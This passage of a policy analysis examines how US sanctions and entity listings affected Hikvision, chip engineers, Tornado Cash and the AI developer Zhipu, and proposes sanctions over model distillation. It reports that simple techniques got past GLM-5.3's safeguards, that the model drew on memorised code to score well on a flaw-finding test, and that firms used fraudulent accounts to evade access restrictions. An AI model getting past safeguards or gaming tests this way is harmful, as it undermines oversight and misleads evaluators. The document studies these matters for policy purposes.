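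Some of the replacement suppliers were foreign rather than Chinese. Companies in countries allied with the United States earned about 14 to 17 percent more revenue after their Chinese customers were listed, according to Crosignani and colleagues. They give the example of ASML, a Dutch company that makes machines for producing advanced chips. Chinese firms bought more from ASML for several years, until the Dutch government restricted its exports too. A broader coalition could have done more in that case than a harsher American listing.

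Listed firms clearly found other suppliers, but there is much less evidence that the new supplies were as good. Quality matters less for a camera, which can work well enough with a modest chip, than for training a frontier model. Self-reliance will weaken the threat of listing for AI developers mainly to the extent that Chinese factories can make advanced chips in large numbers.

### Hikvision's withdrawal from Xinjiang contracts

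Hikvision kept working in Xinjiang after the United States listed it, though it said that it respected human rights and was "taking a hard look" at its operations. IPVM, a publication that covers the surveillance industry, reported in *Hikvision AI Training In Xinjiang Paramilitary Base, Now Denies* that the company was advertising jobs at a paramilitary base that were closed to Uyghurs, and that other advertisements showed it was still working on large surveillance projects in the region. Hikvision deleted the advertisements soon after IPVM asked about them. According to IPVM's *Hikvision Hides Xinjiang R&D Activities*, it also removed evidence of a research centre there. Hikvision therefore first responded to the listing by concealing its activities, much as ZTE did with its false letters.

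In March 2023 the United States listed five of Hikvision's subsidiaries in Xinjiang. Commerce also confirmed that protecting human rights worldwide is a criterion for listing (Wang, *US adds Hikvision subsidiaries from Xinjiang to its trade blacklist*). The 2023 listing was much narrower than the 2019 one, because each subsidiary had a particular project. In December 2024 Hikvision announced that the subsidiaries' contracts with five local governments had ended (Reuters, 2024).

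The withdrawal is the clearest change of conduct by any of the three companies. The contracts dated from 2017 and were supposed to include at least ten years of maintenance, so they had not expired. The second listing may have helped by making those contracts a specific and visible liability. But the withdrawal came more than five years after the parent company's listing, and local governments with little money may have had their own reasons to end the contracts. Ending maintenance also does not remove the cameras, and the police may have found another company to maintain them.

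Hikvision gained no obvious reward from the withdrawal. The parent company was still on the Entity List in 2025, as were SenseTime and Megvii. That June, Canada ordered Hikvision to close its Canadian business on national security grounds. A company spokesperson complained that the decision seemed to be "driven by the parent company’s country of origin", according to GDN Online. Hikvision had an interest in saying so, and Canada may have had good security reasons. Still, another Chinese company could reasonably conclude that giving up a contract over human rights does not protect it from restrictions imposed for other reasons.

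SenseTime is a similar case. It reportedly sold its stake in a security joint venture in Xinjiang in April 2019, and the United States listed it six months later. American officials may have known of other work by the company in the region, but they published no evidence of it, so SenseTime's competitors could not tell whether leaving earlier or more completely would have prevented the listing.

Sanctions also hurt companies that are not listed. Crosignani and colleagues found that after the United States listed one of their Chinese customers, American suppliers ended 50 to 75 percent more relationships with other Chinese customers that were not on any list. They also formed about 40 percent fewer new ones, based on the study's coefficients. The suppliers probably feared that these customers would be listed next or would pass goods on to a listed firm. A careful Chinese AI developer could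 therefore lose suppliers because a reckless competitor was listed.

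## Measures aimed at engineers and programmers: the 2022 chip rule and Tornado Cash

When the United States listed Hikvision and SenseTime, the Chinese state could supply both companies with money and customers. An American engineer has much less protection. Two US measures in 2022 put individuals at legal risk. In August, the United States sanctioned Tornado Cash, a program that hides where cryptocurrency came from. Dutch and American prosecutors also charged its developers. In October, the United States barred Americans from helping to make advanced chips in China without a licence. The October rule named nobody, so it was not strictly a targeted sanction, but it shows how skilled people and their employers respond when the penalty could fall on them personally.

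### How the chip rule worked

American law already barred "US persons", including citizens and permanent residents living abroad, from helping certain foreign weapons programmes. Generally, they broke the law only if they knew their work would serve such a programme. In the October rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) argued that China had merged its civilian and military industries so far that people could no longer easily tell whether their work would do so. From 12 October, five days after the announcement, US persons needed a licence for certain work on advanced chips in China even if they did not know what the chips were for.

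The rule covered shipping equipment and materials to the factories, servicing them there, and "facilitating" the shipments. It applied to foreign items too, so a US citizen who serviced a Japanese machine in a Chinese factory could break the rule even if US export controls did not cover the machine.

Applications to help Chinese-owned factories faced a presumption of denial. Officials estimated that the provision on advanced chip factories would bring in only five extra applications a year, so they apparently expected people to stop work rather than ask permission. Wilfully violating the export rules can lead to 20 years in prison.

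The rule did not forbid Americans from working for a Chinese chip company, but companies interpreted the vague word "facilitating" cautiously. Officials narrowed the rule in October 2023, saying they wanted "maximum impact" and less transfer of know-how, according to Export Compliance Daily. The text in force in August 2026, in eCFR's *Restrictions on specific activities of "U.S. persons"*, covers people who authorise or carry out a delivery, or who service the equipment. It exempts clerical staff and Americans who work for companies based in the United States or certain friendly countries, unless a Chinese company holds a majority stake in the employer.

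### How fast companies withdrew staff

Asia Times reported that engineers from the equipment makers KLA, Lam Research and Tokyo Electron began leaving Chinese factories on the first weekend, before the rule took effect. On 12 October the Dutch company ASML told its US staff to stop all dealings with Chinese customers. By the next day Naura, a Chinese equipment maker, had reportedly told its American employees to stop research work at once (Gordon 2022, *Biden’s chip controls may force Chinese-Americans working in China’s semiconductor firms*).

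Applied Materials, KLA and Lam also started pulling staff out of Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC), China's leading maker of memory chips. Bloomberg's *US Chip Suppliers Pull Back From China’s Yangtze Memory After Biden Ban* notes that the reason was unclear, because the Commerce Department had just put YMTC on a separate list that restricted its purchases. Later that month, YMTC asked American employees in core technical posts to leave, according to Fox Business' *Chinese chip maker fires all American workers*. A person familiar with the decision called it "the right move for employees' personal risk as well".

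These companies moved within days, while Hikvision took five years to end its Xinjiang contracts. But they were complying with a binding rule, and nobody had ordered Hikvision to end its contracts. An engineer also has a simpler choice than a company. Suppose an engineer would gain $500,000 by staying in a Chinese job and would pay $10 million to avoid prison and a ruined career. Leaving is then worthwhile if the chance of prosecution is above 5 percent.

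### Who left, who stayed and who changed nationality

Nobody appears to have published a count of the people who left. Gordon cites a Nikkei Asia estimate that the rule could affect hundreds of executives and professionals. Asia Financial reports that several YMTC employees had already left when the company made its request, but that the total was unclear. YMTC's chief executive, Simon Yang, reportedly held an American passport and had become deputy chair before the announcement.

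The best-documented case is Advanced Micro-Fabrication Equipment (AMEC), a Shanghai company that makes machines for etching chips. Its founder, Gerald Yin, was a naturalised American, and other Americans held senior posts. AMEC first said it was "operating as normal", according to the South China Morning Post's *China chip tool firm AMEC says its business is ‘operating as normal’*. Zhang's *Tech war* reports that two American directors left the board months later, citing personal reasons. Two more Americans then gave up core technical roles but stayed at the company in undisclosed posts, according to Tom's Hardware's *Two execs of China-based chipmaking tools producer resign to meet U.S. requirements*. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much of their expertise AMEC lost.

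Yin changed his nationality from American to Chinese, which allowed him to keep running AMEC, a company worth billions of dollars. AMEC's annual report for 2022 listed him as American, the next one omitted his nationality, and the report for 2024 listed him as Chinese, according to zhangxinyue (2025), writing for the news site TMTPost. According to a January 2026 filing, Yin planned to sell shares to pay taxes connected with the change. Caixin's *From Silicon Valley to Shanghai* (2026) puts the planned sale at 0.046 percent of the company, or about 7 percent of his 0.664 percent stake.

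AMEC gave no reason for Yin's change of nationality, so the link with the rule is an inference. If the rule did cause it, the United States permanently lost its legal leverage over one of the most valuable people the rule covered. A person may need only a new passport to escape such a rule, whereas a firm that relocates has to rebuild its offices and supplier network.

### How China found other engineers

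China had been recruiting chip experts from abroad since 2019, three years before the rule. Reuters' *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival Western chip power* (2025) found signing bonuses that started at 3 million to 5 million yuan, or about $420,000 to $700,000, and help buying a home. Some recruits who had become citizens of other countries reportedly received Chinese passports and kept their foreign ones, although China officially forbids dual citizenship.

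One secret project in Shenzhen used former ASML engineers, some working under false names, to build a prototype of the machine needed to make the most advanced chips. By early 2025 the prototype could generate the right kind of light. It had not produced a working chip by December 2025, and people close to the project thought 2030 was a realistic date for doing so. They also said the prototype would have been nearly impossible to build without the ASML veterans.

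These engineers were not direct replacements for the Americans who had left. But many of them were Chinese-born and had worked in the Netherlands, so a rule about US persons probably did not apply to them. The same sources said that export restrictions had slowed China's chip industry for years. Restrictions on machines and parts probably account for much of the slowdown, and nobody has measured the effect of losing American staff separately.

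### What happened to Tornado Cash

Anyone can see every payment on Ethereum, a public cryptocurrency network. Tornado Cash is a program on that network that hides the link between sender and recipient. Users deposit a standard amount into a shared pool and later withdraw the same amount to a new address. If 1,000 people have each deposited one unit, an observer has about a one in a thousand chance of matching a withdrawal to the right deposit. The program runs by itself, and in 2020 its developers gave up the power to change it.

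The Treasury imposed blocking sanctions on Tornado Cash on 8 August 2022, saying that criminals had used it to launder over $7 billion. *Regulating Decentralized Systems*, a New York Fed study (Brownworth, Durfee and colleagues, 2024), compares use of Tornado Cash before and after the sanctions, up to the end of 2023.

| Measure | Before the sanctions | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average deposits per week | about 1,184 | about 307 |
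| Average withdrawals per week | about 1,093 | about 341 |
| Market value of the token that gives votes on Tornado Cash | $40 million at its peak the day before | about 60% lower within days |

Use of Tornado Cash stayed low, partly because the main websites went offline and some large cryptocurrency exchanges blocked the program's addresses. Users withdrew large sums right after the announcement, but the pools gradually refilled, and all except the one for the largest deposits came to hold more on average than before the sanctions. That was enough to hide new deposits, so Tornado Cash still worked for anyone prepared to use it. Elliptic, a firm that traces cryptocurrency, reported in March 2024 that North Korean hackers were again sending stolen money through it. The sanctions may have deterred cautious users more than the criminals they were meant to stop. Brownworth and colleagues could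 not test this, because they could not tell from the data who the users were or whether American law applied to them.

The study also looked at builders, the specialists who assemble payments into blocks for the network to process. Twelve of them built about 79 percent of the blocks. At first the share of blocks containing Tornado Cash payments generally rose. After a court upheld the sanctions in August 2023, some large builders began leaving these payments out, and two builders then produced over half of the blocks that still included them. Builders did not earn higher fees by including the payments. Brownworth and colleagues conclude that the builders who included them acted on principle, and that others had been waiting to learn what the law required. A sanction that has not been tested in court may therefore deter less than its wording suggests, even when the penalty is severe.

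GitHub, the main website for sharing software, removed the Tornado Cash code and suspended developers' accounts on the day of the sanctions. Copies survived, and Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, soon posted one for teaching and research. In September 2022 the Treasury said that Americans could copy, publish, discuss and teach the code, as long as they did not use it for a prohibited transaction. GitHub then restored it.

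### The appeals ruling and the prosecutions

Six Ethereum users sued the Treasury. The district court gave "heightened deference" to the Treasury's broad definition of property and ruled against the users, according to the law firm BCLP. In November 2024 the Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit reversed in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*. The emergency-powers law lets the president block property in which a foreigner has an interest. The court held that the unchangeable parts of Tornado Cash were not property, because nobody could own them or keep others from using them, as Greenberg Traurig (2024) explains.

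The ruling does not protect all software. Bloomberg Law's *‘Smart Contracts’ Ruling Forces a Blockchain Development Rethink* (2025) stresses that the court distinguished programs that operators can alter or disconnect from programs that nobody can. The Treasury delisted Tornado Cash in March 2025, and in April the district court barred the department from reimposing the same sanctions.

Prosecutors brought separate criminal cases against the developers. Dutch police arrested Alexey Pertsev two days after the sanctions, and in May 2024 a Dutch court sentenced him to five years and four months for money laundering. He appealed. American prosecutors charged two other developers, Roman Storm and Roman Semenov, in August 2023. The Treasury put Semenov on its sanctions list the same day and kept him there when it delisted the program. In August 2025 a New York jury convicted Storm of conspiring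 to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business. The jury could not agree on the charges of conspiring to launder money and to violate sanctions.

There are signs that prosecutions deterred others. In April 2024 American authorities charged the founders of Samourai Wallet, another service for hiding cryptocurrency payments. Within days the company behind a competing service, Wasabi, barred American users, and it stopped running the service that June. This is one of the few cases in which an uncharged business visibly changed course because of what happened to a competitor. However, Samourai's founders faced prison, which a sanctions listing cannot impose.

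### Legal limits on sanctions against published AI

Like Tornado Cash, an open-weight model stays in circulation after its developer loses control of it. The appeals ruling may therefore help people who want to keep using such a model. But a developer usually publishes its weights under a licence and may claim copyright in them, so a court could find that the developer still has a property interest in them. The ruling also binds only the federal courts in Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi.

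A second limit comes from the emergency-powers law itself. Congress amended it so that the president cannot use it to regulate or prohibit, even indirectly, the import or export of "informational materials" in any format. The law's examples include films, artworks and compact discs, but not software or model weights. In 2020 two federal judges relied partly on this exemption when they halted restrictions on the video app TikTok. The government dropped the restrictions before any appeals court decided the question.

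The Treasury reads the exemption narrowly, as covering existing works but not new work made to order. On that reading, an American who downloads finished weights for free from a blocked developer has a fairly strong argument that the exemption applies, but one who pays the developer to adapt the model does not.

Export rules are looser for published software. They generally do not apply to software that anyone can obtain and pass on, and the chip rule for US persons has the same exclusion, which also covers the results of fundamental research. But Commerce wrote these exclusions and can narrow them. Since 2020 it has controlled files ready for 3D-printing a gun, even when they are already online. It could try a similar exception for the weights of a model that helps people build biological weapons.

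Such an exception would face a free-speech challenge. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. Another court agreed a year later that code is speech, but upheld a ban on software for copying DVDs because of what the software did. Model weights are billions of numbers that nobody can read as an argument, so a court might give them less protection than source code. A foreign developer working abroad has no First Amendment rights, according to a 2020 Supreme Court decision, but its American users and the websites that host its models do.

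| Government action | Legal position |
|---|---|
| Freezing a foreign developer's assets and barring Americans from paying it | Settled: the government can do this |
| Restricting the chips that a foreign developer can receive | Settled: the government can do this |
| Using emergency powers to stop Americans downloading published weights | Untested, with the exemption for informational materials a serious obstacle |
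| Requiring a licence to publish weights | Current export rules do not; a new rule would face a free-speech challenge |
| Treating copies already in circulation as blocked property | Doubtful after the Tornado Cash ruling, but untested for AI |

A government that wants to stop a dangerous open-weight release therefore has a stronger case for acting against the developer before the release than against the model afterwards.

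### Whether personal liability is a good deterrent

People with savings, family or career prospects in the sanctioning country have reason to respond quickly, as the week of withdrawals in October 2022 suggests. If enough senior researchers refused to work on a reckless training run, the developer might have to postpone it. The reported departure of three executives from Intellexa, the spyware group, is a small precedent.

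Sanctions are faster than a trial but less fair to the target. The Treasury needs little evidence to freeze a person's assets, and it can show a judge classified evidence that the person never sees. Courts have set some limits. In 2012 a federal appeals court ruled that the Treasury had violated an Oregon charity's right to due process by not properly explaining why it had listed the charity, but held that the error had made no difference to the result. A foreigner without property or other strong ties in the United States may not be able to claim even that right. Storm got a jury and a much higher standard of proof, but his trial ended two years after his indictment, and a reckless developer could train and release several models in that time.

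Vague rules also discourage useful work. The Treasury took five weeks to confirm that a professor could publish the Tornado Cash code. An AI safety researcher who finds a flaw in a sanctioned laboratory's model might reasonably ask a lawyer whether helping to fix it counts as a prohibited service. A rule modelled on the chip controls would protect published findings but not necessarily private help, which is safer than publishing when the flaw is dangerous. Officials could explicitly exempt safety testing, but a laboratory could then describe some of its ordinary research as safety work.

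The China Initiative frightened many scientists who had done nothing wrong. The Justice Department ran this programme from 2018 to 2022 to find scientists who were passing technology to China. Prosecutors charged Gang Chen, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and dropped the case after a year. *Caught in the Crossfire* (2023), by Yu Xie and colleagues, surveyed about 1,300 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities. It found that 72 percent did not feel safe as researchers and 61 percent had thought of leaving the country. These percentages may be too high, because the most worried scientists may have been the most likely to answer. In the model of a developer's choice, such fear among innocent scientists corresponds to a high p_c, the chance that a careful party suffers anyway.

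More than 1,400 Chinese academics gave up their American affiliations in 2021, about 250 (22 percent) more than the year before, according to data Gordon cites from researchers at Princeton, Harvard and MIT. The pandemic and better jobs in China may explain part of the increase, but losing even a few hundred experienced scientists could matter in a field as small as frontier AI research. Those who stayed may have become less productive. A 2024 study of about 113,000 American scientists by Ruixue Jia and colleagues found that, after the National Institutes of Health began investigating foreign ties in 2018, scientists who had worked with Chinese colleagues published less than those who had worked with other foreigners. The gap was larger when the study gave more weight to influential papers.

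A rule for US persons would not bind many of the researchers whom the United States would most want to deter. A 2025 Hoover Institution study of the researchers behind papers from DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI developer, found that more than half had never left China to study or work. They may still care about visas, foreign conferences and jobs abroad. The rule would bind their American-trained colleagues who hold US passports or green cards, but some of those colleagues could respond as Yin did.

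## Zhipu: an AI developer under US restrictions since January 2025

Zhipu, a Beijing company known abroad as Z.ai, is the closest test so far of how being put on the US Entity List affects an AI developer. It grew out of research at Tsinghua University, and it trains large language models and publishes the weights of many of them. Since the United States listed it in January 2025, Zhipu has sold shares to the public, increased its revenue several times over and released an open-weight model that can build working cyberattacks on its own. The listing did not stop the company, but it may have slowed it down.

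### The listing and Zhipu's reply

The Commerce Department added Zhipu and nine related companies to the Entity List on 15 January 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Makes Revisions to the Entity List to Strengthen U.S. National Security* (2025), the companies were advancing China's military modernisation through "the development and integration of advanced artificial intelligence research". The rule in the Federal Register (2025) gave the same short reason for listing all ten and named no military customer or project. Malay Mail (2025) noted that officials would generally refuse licences to supply them.

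Zhipu said the decision "lacked factual basis", according to TechCentral. It also said that it had all the core technology it needed and that the listing would not significantly affect its business, as reported in Yicai Global's *China's Zhipu AI Says Being on US Trade Blacklist Won't Have Big*. It added that it had always followed the highest safety standards, although Commerce had not accused it of unsafe work. Zhipu needed new investors and so had a strong reason to play down the damage, which makes its reply weak evidence that the listing did no harm.

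### Investors after the listing

In March 2025, two months after the US restrictions began, investment funds owned by the cities of Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu put a total of about 1.8 billion yuan (roughly $250 million) into Zhipu. This fits Hayakawa and Yang's finding that state support for a company rises in the first year after its listing.

Zhipu did not have to rely on the state for long. It had planned to go public in mainland China, but by July 2025 it was considering Hong Kong instead, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Challenger Zhipu Said to Weigh Shifting IPO to Hong Kong* (2025). Foreigners can buy shares more easily there, which suggests Zhipu did not expect its place on the Entity List to scare them away. The January 2026 offering raised HK$4.35 billion (about $560 million) and valued Zhipu at $6.7 billion (Caixin Global, 2025), up from about $3 billion in 2024. The Entity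 List entry did not forbid buying Zhipu's shares or giving it legal advice. Eleven large investors committed in advance to buy more than two-thirds of the shares, and the international law firm Linklaters advised Zhipu on US law, according to Conventus Law.

By June, Zhipu was worth about $119 billion and planned to sell more shares, according to Caproasia's *China $119 Billion Hong Kong-Listed Artificial Intelligence Startup Zhipu AI* (2026). Unlike SenseTime, Zhipu faced only the Commerce Department's list when it went public, not the Treasury's investment ban. Its experience suggests that the Commerce list alone does little to keep a promising AI developer from raising money.

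### Sales, prices and chips

Zhipu needs that money to cover its losses, which reached 4.7 billion yuan in 2025 on revenue of 724 million, according to China Daily (2026). Revenue then rose 400 percent in the first half of 2026, to 954 million yuan ($142 million), Mo and Baptista reported for Reuters. Zhipu spent more than twice that amount on research and development in the same six months.

Zhipu's revenue also shifted to its online platform, where customers pay to use models that run on computers Zhipu provides. A year earlier, the platform had brought in only 15 percent of revenue. By the first half of 2026 its share was 86.5 percent, according to Bamboo Works' *Direct Drive does AI* (2026). Sales in the division that installs models on customers' own machines fell by more than half, according to Constellation Research's *Z.ai reports first half results, sales surge*. Zhipu has to supply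 the chips for its online service, whereas customers who run a model in-house have to find their own. The online service's growth has therefore made Zhipu more dependent on the kind of hardware that the United States is trying to withhold.

Zhipu has shown signs of strain. In January 2026 it capped daily sales of its subscription for programmers because it was short of computing power, and the next month it raised the price by about 30 percent. A JP Morgan analyst cited by China Daily estimated that Zhipu raised its prices for processing text by 83 percent in the first three months of the year. However, a company can raise prices that much only if customers badly want the product. Zhipu could also have run short of chips simply because demand grew faster than expected, and American developers have had shortages too.

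Zhipu has turned to Chinese chips for part of its work. In January 2026 it released GLM-Image, an image generator that it said it had trained entirely on Huawei hardware. GLM-Image has about 16 billion weights, while Zhipu's most capable language model in 2026 had 320 billion, so GLM-Image does not show that Huawei's chips alone could have trained the larger model. Chinese developers can also rent advanced chips abroad or buy smuggled ones, which makes it hard to tell how much the restrictions limited Zhipu's access to them.

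According to Mo, Pan and Chen, China remained Zhipu's main market in early 2026, although the company was expanding in Southeast Asia. Its models reach more places than its sales do. For example, Cerebras, an American chip company, has offered them on its own cloud service. The listing restricts what Americans may send to Zhipu, so it does not stop them from downloading its models.

### GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3

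Zhipu released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the US government as part of the standards agency NIST, found that it was probably the most capable open-weight model at the time. CAISI rated its overall ability close to that of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released six months earlier, and its ability to carry out cyberattacks close to that of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated that GLM-5.2 trailed the best closed models by four to seven months in cyber ability. It had measured a gap of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

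Zhipu announced its next model, GLM-5.3, on 14 August. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the company warned that the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that it would have to delay releasing the weights for two weeks for testing and stronger controls. Baptista and Chen report that Zhipu trained the model to reject malicious tasks and added systems to screen requests and monitor the model's work. Zhipu acknowledged that it could not control how people used the model after release. It then published the weights under a licence that lets anyone modify them and build products on them, as *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes.

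Outside testers soon confirmed the warning. Anthropic had announced its own model, Claude Mythos Preview, in April and restricted access because of its hacking ability. In September, Anthropic's researchers reported that GLM-5.3 was similarly good at building complete, working attacks on software flaws without human help. Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, reports that the model succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts, against 56 for Mythos Preview. That difference could easily be due to chance. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) also found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on.

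Anthropic competes with Zhipu and has an interest in making the release look irresponsible, but testers with less at stake reached broadly similar conclusions about the model's ability:

- CAISI found in its assessment of 17 September that GLM-5.3 was the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far.
- The security company Irregular gave it 13 simulated attacks with many dependent steps. It refused none and completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model, according to Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*.
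- Japan's AI Safety Institute found that its ability to develop attack code was more than double that of its predecessor, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

The research group Epoch AI rated GLM-5.3 slightly lower. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that on Epoch AI's index of cyber ability, the model matched the level the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. Counting from August, that is January or February 2026, before Mythos Preview. The two findings are compatible if GLM-5.3 is unusually good at building exploits and weaker at other parts of an attack. Some of its test scores may also overstate its ability. Irregular separately tested whether the model could find flaws planted in open-source code, and in about 80 percent of the successful runs Irregular examined, the model had drawn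 on code it remembered from training.

Two House committees took the more alarming view. In November 2026 the Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party reported that GLM-5.3 was comparable to a model "deemed too dangerous for general release just five months earlier". They cited an American developer's tests for this comparison. They also said that anyone could remove the safeguards with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing.

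Releasing the weights looks reckless by the standard of matching safeguards to known dangers, because Zhipu knew what the model could do and that its controls would not work once the weights were public. The company argued that small security teams and volunteer programmers need strong tools too, and Fasano and colleagues accept that defenders can benefit. Blanco cites the AI researcher Nathan Lambert as saying that no serious attack had been publicly attributed to GLM-5.3 by 6 October. That is mildly reassuring at best, since attackers rarely reveal their tools and a model running on a private computer leaves no record with its developer.

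### What the listing may have caused

Zhipu may have lost a lot of revenue because of the listing even though it grew fast. Nobody can observe how it would have done without the listing, so its growth does not show that the listing failed. Albertson and colleagues found that listed Chinese firms lost 58 percent of their revenue on average. If Zhipu lost the same share, its revenue in the first half of 2026 would have been about 2.3 billion yuan without the listing, or twelve times the figure for a year earlier instead of five.

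Comparing Zhipu with Chinese developers that were not on the US Entity List makes a loss of that size look unlikely. One of them, its rival MiniMax, also went public in Hong Kong in January 2026. The Standard's *China's Zhipu AI revenue quintuples in first half, loss narrows* gives the figures for MiniMax, except its 2025 revenue, which is calculated from the growth rate.

| | Zhipu (on the Entity List) | MiniMax (not on it) |
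|---|---|---|
| Revenue, first half of 2025 | $27 million | about $30 million |
| Revenue, first half of 2026 | $142 million | $117 million |
| Growth | 400% | 283% |
| Adjusted net loss | up 12% | more than doubled |

Zhipu started slightly behind and finished ahead. It also did well on technical tests. In August, its GLM-5.3 ranked second on a test of difficult software projects, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, according to KrASIA. A month after GLM-5.2 came out, UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3, from the unlisted Chinese developer Moonshot, and found that its cyber ability was well below the frontier.

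The United States did not choose Zhipu at random, which weakens the comparison with MiniMax. Officials may have picked Zhipu for its strong researchers and good government connections, both of which would have helped it grow anyway. MiniMax also sells different products, and two companies are a very small sample.

At least on paper, the listing denied Zhipu two options open to unlisted Chinese developers. Until April 2025 they could buy Nvidia's H20, a chip designed to stay within US limits, without a licence. Since January 2026 they have also been able to apply for better chips with some hope of approval. eWeek's *Zhipu Leads China’s ‘AI Tigers’ With Hong Kong IPO* reports that the listing limited Zhipu's access to some American technologies and suppliers. But Zhipu could still rent computing from Chinese cloud companies that were not on the list, including very large ones run by two of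 its investors, Alibaba and Tencent.

I think this evidence most likely shows a modest slowdown. The figures Zhipu and MiniMax reported are consistent with a loss of anywhere from nothing to perhaps a third of revenue.

If the restrictions reduced Zhipu's revenue by a third, it would otherwise have grown more than sevenfold, which is fast but not absurd for a company whose online sales rose about 28-fold. The upper figure of a third is a rough judgement. Chips may also have mattered less to Zhipu's progress if it learned from the outputs of American models, as the House committees say major Chinese developers did.

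The listing could even have encouraged Zhipu to publish its weights. A company short of chips gains more from an open release, because others can then run the model on their own hardware. But DeepSeek and Moonshot, neither of which is on the list, also publish their weights, so the listing isn't needed to explain Zhipu's choice.

### Why restraint had no evident reward

The United States listed Zhipu for helping the Chinese military. It did not offer to remove the company from the list in return for better safeguards, or threaten to list other developers for having worse ones. GLM-5.3 is therefore not evidence that the threat of listing fails to deter recklessness.

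Zhipu had done more on safety than most of its Chinese competitors, at least on paper. In May 2024 it was the only Chinese company among the first 16 to sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, voluntary promises made at a summit in Seoul. Signatories were to publish their plans for handling severe risks by February 2025. Commerce listed Zhipu a month before that deadline, and the company does not appear to have met it. The listing may not be the reason, but other Chinese developers could see that signing had not protected Zhipu from being listed.

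Zhipu's later safety efforts did not get it off the list, where it remained in November 2026. CAISI (2026) found that GLM-5.2's safeguards were harder to bypass than those of the other Chinese open-weight models it tested, although users who ran the model themselves could remove them. A researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing safety consultancy, said the delay of GLM-5.3 was the first time to their knowledge that a Chinese laboratory had publicly justified holding back weights on safety grounds, according to *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026). The House committees' report has an annex on Zhipu and the Chinese military's Cyberspace Force, so the original accusation has not been dropped.

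The model of a listed firm's choice shows roughly how weak the incentive was. Suppose the listing would still cost Zhipu $5 billion, the company could evade half of that cost, and excellent safeguards would raise its chance of removal from the list by one percentage point. The safeguards would then be worth $25 million to Zhipu, about one month's revenue in the first half of 2026. That might pay for a short delay, but hardly for keeping the weights private.

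Zhipu still had a lot to lose from blocking sanctions. A 10 percent fall from its June market value would have cost shareholders almost $12 billion. In the two weeks before the weights of GLM-5.3 came out, a government that wanted to deter the release could have threatened to impose blocking sanctions if Zhipu released the model without passing specific tests. The government would have had to act quickly and persuade Zhipu that passing the tests would spare it from those sanctions.

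### Whether the listing cut off contact on safety

When the US Commerce Department listed Zhipu, MLex's *Addition of China's Zhipu to US entity list to hit international cooperation* (2025) predicted damage to Zhipu's cooperation with foreigners. For safety work, Americans may legally talk to Zhipu and test its models, but they might need a licence to give it unpublished technical help, and officials would probably refuse it.

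There is no clear public example of a safety exchange that the listing ended, and political distrust would have limited such exchanges anyway. The timing of the government tests might suggest that the listing had some effect. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared while Moonshot's weights were still due for release. CAISI published its findings on GLM-5.3 about three weeks after Zhipu's weights were out, too late to affect the decision to release them. But the agencies may have tested Kimi K3 through Moonshot's public service without the company's help, so the difference in timing may have had more to do with access to the two models than with the Entity List.

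## The 2026 threat to sanction Chinese developers for copying US models

Zhipu had been on the Entity List for just over a year when American companies accused three of its Chinese competitors, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of copying their models on a huge scale. Over the following months, US officials and members of Congress raised the possibility of sanctioning the three developers. As of early December 2026, the Commerce Department does not appear to have listed any of them, so the episode tests only the threat of sanctions. The accusations concern copying rather than unsafe development, but the two overlap if a copied model has weaker safeguards than the original.

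### What the American companies alleged

Distillation means training a "student" AI model on the outputs of a strong "teacher" model. A developer sends the teacher many questions and trains the student to give similar answers. The student gains some of the teacher's ability at a fraction of the cost. Developers often distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. The dispute is about distilling a competitor's model without permission, through accounts opened under false pretences.

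Suspicion of copying grew in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, a model that seemed to rival OpenAI's o1 for a reported training cost of about $6 million. In February 2026 three American developers made detailed accusations, which Just Security summarises. Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, which it said had focused on programming and the use of software tools. OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek employees had got around its access restrictions to collect outputs. Google described similar attempts on its Gemini models and said they had increased over the previous year.

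To deter copying, a threat of sanctions has to outweigh the benefit to the developer. The number of exchanges does not show how large that benefit was, and outsiders can't easily measure it, because it depends on what the developer asked and how well it used the answers.

### The proposed sanctions

In March, Just Security, an online law and policy journal, published a plan to sanction the three developers in phases.

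| Phase | Measures | Targets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Entity List, with a presumption of denial | DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax |
| 2 | A ban on US cloud companies supplying computing for training; asset freezes on individuals; listing as military or surveillance firms | The developers, and the executives, engineers and account brokers involved in the copying |
| 3 | Full blocking sanctions and secondary sanctions | The developers, and foreign cloud providers and chip dealers that keep serving them |

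The government would start full blocking only if the developers did not change their conduct. At each step it would tell them how to get relief, for example by making verifiable commitments to end the copying and dismantle the account networks. NSO and Zhipu never got such terms. Verification would be difficult, because a drop in the copying that American developers detect could mean either that a Chinese developer had stopped or that it had become better at hiding it.

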